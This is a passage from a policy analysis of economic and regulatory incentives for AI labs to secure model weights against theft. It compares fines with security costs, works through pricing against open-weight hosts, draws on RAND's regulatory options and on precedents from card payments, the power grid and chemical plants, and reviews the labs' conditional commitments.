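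Trump called the accord morally binding, but it carries no fine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the plan for outside audits and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a stricter rule, but the question is fair when each company picks and pays its own auditor. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, also reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. That should be a smaller obstacle for weight security, because security firms have long tested networks, buildings and staff.

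### Fines compared with savings

Anthropic's computing expense was about $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including some expensive short-term capacity. Adding 5% for security would cost about $490 million a quarter. The overhead on serving alone would be at most that much, because the expense also includes training. At $490 million a quarter, a company that skipped the security would save $1 million, California's maximum fine, every four and a half hours.

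A company that cared only about money would skip a security measure if

*S* > *qF* + *D*

where *S* is the yearly saving, *q* is the chance of a fine that year, *F* is the size of the fine and *D* is the increase in the company's own expected losses from theft. The table sets *D* at zero to isolate the effect of the fine. It multiplies Anthropic's third-quarter figures by four, which gives $39.4 billion in computing expense and $67.8 billion in revenue. A fine of 3% of that revenue would be $2.04 billion.

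| Cost of the security measure | Saving per year from skipping it | Number of $1 million fines that would cancel the saving | Yearly chance of a 3% fine that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all computing | $1.97 billion | 1,972 | 97% |
| 5% of half the computing | $986 million | 986 | 48% |
| 1% of half the computing | $197 million | 197 | 10% |

The American fines are far too small to change the decision in any row, unless a court counts hundreds of separate violations. The European fine is large enough to matter, and it is more effective when security costs less. If protection takes up 5% of all computing, it is barely worth buying even when detection is nearly certain. A developer with well-tuned serving software would be closer to the bottom row, where a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine is enough to justify buying protection.

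There is no record from which to estimate the chance of a fine, because the Commission has had its powers for only four months. If it learned of weak security only after a theft, a fine could be no more likely than a discovered theft. With the 10% yearly risk from the earlier example, and every theft discovered, the expected fine would be at most $204 million, just enough to pay for the cheapest measure in the table. Reports to the AI Office could make a fine more likely by exposing poor security before a theft.

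The Act bases the fine on turnover in the previous financial year, which helps a company that is growing fast. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue matched its third, its 2026 revenue would be about $50 billion, and a fine in 2027 could not exceed $1.5 billion. A company might also save money for several years before it pays a fine. Over five years, the saving in the bottom row would reach $986 million, still less than half of the $2.04 billion fine, but the saving in the top row would be almost five times the fine.

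Losing access to the European market would cost more than any of these fines. If a developer with Anthropic's revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, a suspension would cost it about $1.1 billion in sales each month, and the losses would exceed the maximum fine within two months. The threat is less credible for the most popular models, because the Commission might hesitate to cut European businesses off from a model they depend on.

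The European fine is proportionately heavier for small companies. For a provider with €200 million in revenue, the €15 million maximum is 7.5% of revenue instead of 3%. But a company close to failure may be unable to pay it.

### What good security earns

Governments can also reward security, most directly by refusing to buy from companies that lack it. US agencies usually buy cloud services that have passed FedRAMP, a federal programme in which an assessor checks a service against a long list of security controls. FedRAMP grades each service by the harm that would follow if government information leaked, changed or became unavailable, so it is mainly about user data. Its controls on staff access and logging also help protect any weights inside the approved system, but not copies on the developer's research machines.

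Defence contracts may do more. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to write cybersecurity and physical security requirements for the AI it buys, with theft among the risks to address, and to put them into its contracting rules. If the rules cover every copy of a model's weights, the developer must raise its security everywhere or lose the contract. It can build one well-guarded site and leave the rest of its business unchanged if the rules cover only the machines that serve the department.

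So far the money has been modest for the largest companies. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if all $200 million were profit, it would cover only about 40% of the $490 million upper bound for one quarter. The following month, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to federal agencies for $1, which left no margin to spend on security. A $200 million contract would matter much more to a developer with $500 million in revenue, and might be the best reason such a company has to provide more security than its commercial customers ask for.

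Companies that sign the EU's Code get somewhat lighter treatment, because the AI Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. If signing halved the maximum fine in the example above, it would save a company about $1 billion, but only if the company had broken the rules and been caught. Signing also gives a company a clearer idea of what the Commission wants, which may be worth more because it saves legal work and reduces the risk of a delayed release.

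Protection from lawsuits is weaker. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. American courts generally treat compliance with a regulation as evidence that a company took care, not as a complete defence. Good security records would help a developer that was sued after a theft, but it could still lose.

Insurance currently adds little incentive to secure weights. Insurers often require basic measures such as multifactor authentication before selling cyber insurance, and they may charge less for better ones. But typical policies cover costs such as investigating a breach and notifying customers, and exclude the value of stolen intellectual property, which is most of what a developer would lose. The discounts are also small. A developer paying $10 million a year for insurance would save $2 million if strong controls earned it a 20% discount, which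 is less than half of what a 5% overhead costs Anthropic in a day.

### Whether the rules raise spending or produce paperwork

Supporters of the current rules can point to the content of the European Code, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests may indicate the norms that will shape frontier AI governance worldwide. A developer that meets the Code in Europe would also save little by guarding the same weights less carefully elsewhere, since a thief needs only one unprotected copy.

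Companies may have already chosen to do much of this spending. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the Code's third draft with the measures that leading AI companies had adopted voluntarily. Where a company already follows a measure, the Code adds no cost beyond the reporting. But it makes the measure harder to drop later, so it could prevent cuts if falling prices shrink margins.

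Critics have the better case on the American measures. The California legislature said its aim was "to create more transparency", and the state laws mostly reward a company for describing its security accurately. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the accord keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation. Publication may still help, because employees can compare a company's promises with what they see at work, and SB 53 protects those who report serious dangers. Regulators could also strengthen the law in practice, since it is still new. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries it out will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

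The fifth premise is therefore too strong for security at about SL3. European law gives a developer that would otherwise neglect this security a real financial reason to pay for it, provided the AI Office has enough staff to detect the neglect. The premise holds for SL4 and SL5, because no current rule clearly requires a developer to withstand attacks by a capable state, and no reward comes close to covering the cost.

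## Ways to place the same security obligations on every competitor

A rule requiring every closed-weight company to pay for strong security would change the two-company game, because none would lose customers to a closed-weight rival that spent less on it. But such a rule cannot cover open-weight hosts, and their prices limit how much of the security cost closed-weight companies can recover.

### Two labs and an open-weight host

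Suppose two closed-weight labs, A and B, sell equally good models. Each spends $1 to serve a million tokens, and competition keeps the price at $2. A host sells a weaker open-weight model for $1.10. Strong weight security would cost each lab another 20 cents per million tokens.

If only lab A pays the 20 cents for security, it has to keep its price at $2 to avoid losing customers, so it keeps 80 cents instead of $1. If a rule makes both labs pay, both can charge $2.20 and keep $1, as long as their customers don't leave for the host. Customers will pay the labs at most the host's price plus whatever the labs' lead in quality is worth to them. The labs can pass on the full 20 cents only if that maximum is at least $2.20.

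| Value of the labs' lead to buyers | Most the labs can charge | Price before the rule | Price when both labs pay | Lab A keeps if it pays alone | Each lab keeps if both pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $3.10 | $2.00 | $2.20 | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| $1.00 | $2.10 | $2.00 | $2.10 | $0.80 | $0.90 |
| $0.20 | $1.30 | $1.30 | $1.30 | $0.10 | $0.10 |

In the bottom row, the host's price already limits what the labs can charge. Each lab kept 30 cents before the rule and keeps 10 cents after it. The rule takes away lab B's advantage over lab A, but lab A recovers none of the cost.

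In 2026, the large, expensive models faced the least competition from open-weight models, and their theft would probably do the most damage. Labs could therefore have recovered most of the cost of security from the models that most needed protection.

Even when the labs can pass on the full cost, some customers will buy less. With an elasticity of 1.2, the figure for OpenRouter in late 2026, a 10% price rise from $2.00 to $2.20 would reduce both the labs' token sales and their earnings from serving by about 11%. Lab A would still do better than if it paid alone, which would cost it 20% of those earnings.

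### Duties that can also bind the host

All three sellers handle customers' prompts, so a law can require all three to protect user data and report breaches. It can also require service integrity, meaning that they run the advertised model on unaltered software. A host that secretly substituted a cheaper model would cheat its customers, and an intruder who tampered with the host's copy of the weights could harm those customers. Only the duty to prevent copying of the weights doesn't apply to the host, because its weights are already public.

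Shared security obligations raise the host's costs too, so the labs can charge more. Suppose 5 of the 20 cents pays for protected hardware, and a privacy law makes the host buy the same hardware. The host's price rises to $1.15, and in the bottom row of the table, the labs can then charge $1.35 and keep 15 cents instead of 10.

Such a law would need to be worth its cost to users. If its real purpose were to help the labs, it would amount to a tax on open-weight models. It would also not apply to companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

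A developer can escape a duty to guard secret weights by publishing them. A lab that depends on token sales would lose far more money by publishing than by paying for security. But Meta makes no money directly from Muse Spark Open, and a large security bill could push a company in that position towards release. Anyone could then get the model without stealing it. A strict rule on theft therefore needs a second rule on when a developer may publish a dangerous model.

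### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues at RAND studied American security rules in industries such as nuclear power, health care and defence, and held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They then described four ways to raise security at AI developers.

Under government-enforced standards, Congress would authorize a federal agency to set rules for all developers of high-risk models. Developers of the largest models would have to defend against attacks by nation-states, at roughly SL3 to SL4, and let government teams try to break in. Developers of smaller models would undergo yearly audits or certify their own compliance.

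The US government could extend FedRAMP, its programme for authorising cloud services for federal use, to AI developers. An accredited assessor would test each developer, and the required security level would rise to SL5 for models that handle secret data. A developer that failed to fix a problem could lose its federal customers.

With industry certification, a consortium of developers would write the standards, accredit auditors and publish a list of the companies that passed. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to follow the rules. The last approach would leave security to each company, and the government would offer help such as intelligence about attackers.

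Mitch and colleagues give higher ratings to approaches that burden the industry less. The table reverses their ratings, so "high" means a heavy burden.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
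| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues based these ratings on judgement, and they say too little public data exists to show which existing rules produce the best security. They also rate the burden of industry certification inconsistently, calling it moderate in another table.

They rate government standards highest because a law can cover every high-risk developer, with penalties for those that disobey. That reasoning holds only if the agency enforcing the law has enough inspectors. The US health department enforces the security rules for medical records at more than a million organisations. Its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, falling to 60 people at one point, while complaints and incidents rose. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch, which makes the high rating more plausible.

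Mitch and colleagues suggest much larger fines than those in the state laws. A critical violation would bring an immediate fine of $10 million and, for example, $5 million for each further day. That comes to about $1.8 billion after a year, but they also suggest capping total fines, for example at 2% of annual revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion is about $67.8 billion a year, so a 2% cap would be about $1.36 billion. That is more than the $986 million a year Anthropic could save by skipping a security measure that uses 5% of half its computing, but less than the $1.97 billion it could save if the measure used 5% of all its computing. The agency's proposed power to halt training or deployment would therefore be the stronger threat.

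The burden rating measures the total cost to the industry, so it is a poor guide to which rules a careful lab would prefer. In the three-seller example, suppose buyers value the labs' lead at $2 and a rule costs both labs 40 cents per million tokens. Both would raise their price to $2.40 and sell about 20% fewer tokens. Lab A would lose about as much as if it alone paid 20 cents per million tokens. A careful lab might therefore lose no more under a demanding law than under a modest voluntary standard that its rival ignored.

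Federal authorisation gets a middling rating more for its limited coverage than for its standards, since a developer can avoid the rules by not selling to the government. Mitch and colleagues note that developers already offer models to agencies through approved clouds without applying the full set of controls to their own development systems. An authorisation that covered only the approved cloud would not protect copies of the weights held elsewhere.

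They rate industry certification low because nobody has to join. They add that industry-led schemes in other sectors, such as card payments and electricity, still depend on powers granted by government. They are right about electricity, but the card companies enforce their standard mainly through contracts.

### Card payments

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets 12 requirements for businesses that handle card details, including controls on network access. The major card networks created it after widespread fraud. A shop that wants to accept cards needs an agreement with a bank, and the bank needs one with Visa, Mastercard or another network. Each agreement passes the standard down to the next party, so a careful shop knows that its competitors have agreed to the same rules.

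The largest merchants have an assessor check them every year. Most small ones fill in a questionnaire, and many also need regular automated scans of their networks. A merchant that can't meet a requirement as written may use another measure if it proves that the measure achieves the same objective.

When a merchant breaks the rules, the card network can fine the merchant's bank, which usually passes the fine on. Commonly quoted fines run from $5,000 to $100,000 a month, which a large retailer could easily afford. Losing the right to accept cards would be far worse, since it would put many shops out of business.

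The results are mixed. Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some approved scanners missed known weaknesses, so businesses with serious flaws still received certificates. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and two months later thieves began stealing the details of about 40 million cards from its systems. Target later agreed to pay up to $67 million to banks that had issued Visa cards.

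That payment points to one reason the system works. When a shop leaks card numbers, banks have to replace the cards and cover much of the fraud, so the companies that write the contracts want the shop to be careful. The nearest equivalents in AI are the cloud companies and chip makers that nearly every lab depends on. They could require SL3 or SL4 in their contracts, but a stolen model would cost them little. A strict cloud company could also lose a valuable customer to a lax one, so they would all have to adopt the same terms, as the card networks did.

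### Electricity

North American power companies share electricity, so a failure at one can spread to many. After a 1965 blackout cut off more than 30 million people, the industry set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and adopted voluntary standards, which some companies did not fully follow. NERC itself asked for legal powers, and Congress made compliance mandatory in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

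NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards (NERC CIP) cover the security of the main grid. The industry drafts them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them and can enforce them. Regional bodies under NERC audit the companies. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day, but settlements are usually much smaller. In 2019 NERC announced a then-record $10 million penalty for 127 violations, many of them long-running.

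The penalty shows that auditors do find failures, but also that a large company can break many of the rules for years. According to Mitch and colleagues, a 2019 government review found that the standards themselves did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards organisation.

Federal law lets owners of transmission lines, unlike AI labs, recover the prudent costs of meeting mandatory standards through regulated rates. If a utility with two million customers spends $24 million a year on security, it can add $1 to each monthly bill, and its customers cannot switch to a cheaper grid with worse security. But a company sure of recovering its costs has less reason to look for cheaper protection, so regulators have to check its spending. Power plants that sell in competitive markets have no such guarantee, so they are in much the same position as the labs.

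A government could imitate regulated rates by charging a levy on every token sold, including tokens from open-weight models, and paying the proceeds to labs that pass a security audit. If the labs in the earlier example sold half of all tokens, a levy of 10 cents per million would cover the 20 cents per million they spend on security. In the bottom row of the table, the host's price would rise to $1.20 and the labs' to $1.40, and each lab would again keep 30 cents. The host's customers would object that they were paying to protect someone else's secrets. The best answer is that a theft could harm them too, but it could equally harm people who buy no tokens, so general taxation would be a fairer source of the money.

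### Chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) applied to sites that held enough dangerous chemicals to attract terrorists. The programme classed about 3,200 of the roughly 45,000 chemical facilities in the United States, or 7%, as high-risk, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Each high-risk site had to meet 18 performance standards in areas such as fencing, staff vetting and cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) approved each site's plan but let the owner choose the measures.

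MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that CISA's inspectors made 160 visits a month and found a problem on more than a third of them. At that rate, they would have found problems at more than 600 sites a year. CISA usually gave owners time to fix a fault, but it could also impose daily fines or order a site to stop operating. The agency's director said the programme had improved security at high-risk sites by nearly 60%, but this was the agency's own estimate.

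The programme ended in July 2023 because Congress let its legal authority expire. *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) reports that the House voted 409 to 1 for an extension, but opponents blocked the bill in the Senate. Senator Rand Paul argued that the rules burdened businesses, kept newcomers out and duplicated other programmes. A 2021 government review had found some duplicate requirements in six of the eight chemical security programmes it compared with CFATS. In 2025 Mitch and colleagues reported that CISA still could not enforce the standards.

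Once the law lapsed, owners no longer had to maintain their security plans. The Congressional Research Service expected that some would keep equipment such as fences and cameras but might stop paying people to monitor and maintain it. Owners also lost the ability to check staff against the federal terrorist watchlist. Those checks had identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

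An AI security law could lapse in the same way. A lab would probably keep a shielded building it had already paid for, but in a bad quarter it might cancel break-in tests or leave guard posts empty. Permanent legal authority would reduce the risk, as would writing the same duties into cloud contracts and insurance policies.

### Competitors the rule might miss

*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that stricter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let companies in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. This is a serious objection to rules that delay releases. It is a weaker objection to rules that make companies pay to guard their weights, because the strongest Chinese competitors publish theirs and would have nothing to guard under any country's law.

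A foreign lab that keeps its weights secret could gain an advantage from lax rules in its own country. The European Union avoids this within its own market by applying the AI Act to any company that sells there, wherever it is based. The United States could set a similar condition. Poor security also helps foreign rivals if they steal the model. Anthropic told investors that its weights are valuable targets for state-sponsored spies.

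The US government has shown that it can interrupt sales of particular models. In June 2026, according to Zhou, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended all customers' access until the government lifted the restrictions. The government could use such powers to enforce a security standard. But an order that names one company's models gives its rivals the advantage that a uniform rule is meant to remove, so the conditions would have to cover every comparable model.

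Company-size thresholds create similar gaps domestically. If a rule starts at $500 million in revenue, a lab just below that level can undercut one just above it. CFATS avoided this by classifying sites mainly by the chemicals they held, because a small plant with a large tank of chlorine is still dangerous. The equivalent for AI would be a threshold based on what a model can do. Mitch and colleagues suggest using the amount of training computation as a proxy, with the strictest tier above 10²⁶ operations. Computation is easier to measure than capability, but more efficient training methods will let labs build dangerous models while staying below a fixed threshold, so the regulator would also need to test models.

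A rule that binds only AI labs would leave part of the defence to cloud companies with no duty to provide it. A lab that rents machines can control its software and staff, but the cloud company controls the building and the people who repair the machines. PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, deals with this by requiring merchants and their suppliers to agree in writing on who handles which requirement. An AI rule could do the same and let an auditor certify a data centre once for all its tenants, so that small labs would not have to build their own data centres.

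Independent auditors would be safer enforcers of the security rules than cloud companies. Google, for example, rents machines to Anthropic and sells a competing model. If Google enforced the rules, it could learn about Anthropic's systems or make it harder for Anthropic to operate.

### When rivals write the rules

Competition law limits what labs can include in a standard they agree on among themselves. They can usually adopt common technical rules if the rules benefit customers more than they harm competition, but they cannot agree on prices, including a shared surcharge to pay for security.

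In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to careless and dangerous work. The court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger. Labs that agreed to keep token prices high to pay for security would almost certainly lose for the same reason.

Companies also cannot safely use a standard to exclude a rival product. In 1988 the court ruled against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had helped pack a standards meeting with people recruited to vote against plastic conduit. Closed-weight labs that wrote a standard no open-weight host could meet might face a similar case. A government can avoid most of these problems by writing the standard itself and letting each lab set its own prices.

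Large companies can still lobby for rules that hurt smaller rivals. Suppose audits, reports and security staff cost every lab at least $20 million a year. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 4% for a company with $500 million in revenue. Small defence contractors already complain about this kind of burden. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see security requirements as a significant barrier to government work.

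Security Boulevard's *CISA Urges Congress to Reauthorize Key Chemical Security Program* (2023) reports that almost a dozen trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the Senate to bring back CFATS, the federal chemical security programme. Their members may have valued the programme, or wanted newcomers to bear costs they had already paid.

It is better to reduce small labs' security costs than to exempt them, because exemptions would leave dangerous weights poorly guarded. A government could offer these labs free testing and advice or help them rent space in a certified data centre. Anthropic's policy says regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, which is sensible for paperwork but riskier for protection against theft.

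### Passing an audit without being secure

Any common standard can turn into a checklist. Detailed rules are easier to check and apply equally to everyone, but a company may follow them and ignore a new kind of attack. The rules can also become outdated. A 2020 review found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

Rules that set a goal leave companies free to choose the best method, but auditors may disagree on whether a company has met the goal. For AI, Mitch and colleagues favour fixed basic controls for everyone and goals for protection against states.

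Letting companies assess their own compliance has worked badly. The US Defense Department at first allowed contractors to declare that they met its cybersecurity rules. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors without multifactor authentication, a basic measure even at SL1. The department now requires outside assessments for many contracts.

A lab can test its weight security more directly than with a checklist by placing a decoy file as large as its real weights on the same systems and hiring a team to steal it. If the team succeeds, the lab has failed, even if its paperwork is complete. An unsuccessful attempt is weaker evidence, because a state could bring more time, money and skill. Regulators would still need to examine the lab's security design and repeat the test as attackers improve.

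### Making security cheaper for everyone

A government can also raise security by lowering its price, without requiring anyone to buy it. In the earlier example based on Gordon and Loeb's model, cheaper protection led a developer with $2 billion at stake to buy security it would otherwise have skipped, even though no rule required its competitors to do the same.

Security research is a good candidate for public money because one lab's discovery can protect every lab, including rivals that did not help pay for it. Nevo proposes that US agencies fund tools for SL5 over two to three years, including tamper-resistant AI hardware and methods for finding and replacing insecure software. Small pilot data centres that serve models but do not train them would come before any full-scale facility. The government would own the full-scale facilities and run them with private partners, as it does its national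 laboratories.

Nevo aims to have the tools ready so that the government or the labs can quickly raise security if a model turns out to need it. Labs would then avoid the inconvenience of SL5 for most models. But research funding covers only inventing the tools. Each lab would still have to pay for guards and vetted staff and absorb any lost throughput, and a lab under price pressure could leave the new tools unused.

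Taxpayers might also ask why they should help a company with $131 billion in the bank. The case for public funding is strongest for work that prevents harm to outsiders and that every lab can use. A government could require recipients to share their results, and could require labs that use a public facility to meet a common security standard everywhere else they keep the weights.

Unlike private firms, government testers may draw on classified knowledge of how foreign spies work. They also spend longer on each test. CISA's team once spent eight months attacking a federal agency, while Mitch and colleagues found that commercial tests typically last two to three months. CISA already tests some private organisations for free, but its team lost staff in 2025, and labs may not want officials inside their networks. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises in which the attackers and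 the lab's defenders work together openly.

The government could also check the backgrounds of staff who can access the weights. Ordinary security clearances are limited to US citizens, so requiring them would exclude many leading AI researchers. The government could instead check only for links to foreign intelligence services and tell the lab whether each person passed. This check would still need safeguards against mistakes, since an innocent person could lose a job because of an outdated record.

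Labs can also save money by sharing engineering. If three labs would each spend $300 million developing the same secure serving software, a joint project with the same $300 million budget would cost each of them $100 million. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from SL2 to SL4 with existing security standards and found several with no detailed standard, including limits on outgoing data. Labs could sensibly start with those gaps, because they gain little commercially from solving them separately. American law reduces the antitrust risks of joint research, provided the labs do not use the research to coordinate prices or releases.

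### What the labs promise if others act

Several labs have said that their precautions depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind likewise says in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

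DeepMind's and OpenAI's definite plans for security were modest at the time. Nevo points out that DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI did not name a concrete security level for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism.

Anthropic has set out its conditions in the most detail. When it turned SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry, it also dropped its promise to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time, although GovAI notes that it did not weaken any existing protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaces that promise with commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic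 will delay its own models until its overall protection matches or exceeds theirs. It also promises a similar delay if it has a clear lead. If only one competitor adopts a better protection, at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay its models.

The policy also suggests that a common regime could make security cheaper. Labs bound by credible rules would not need to guard against theft by one another, so each could concentrate on attackers outside the regime. The saving would be small if the main threat is a hostile state, since defences against a state would also stop most commercial spies.

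Anthropic concludes that outside bodies should ultimately decide whether each developer's safety case is good enough. It promises to act if it has strong evidence about its competitors' protections, but a lab cannot inspect a rival's security, and no rival will publish details that could help thieves. Unless independent auditors supply that evidence, every lab could keep such a promise without improving its security.
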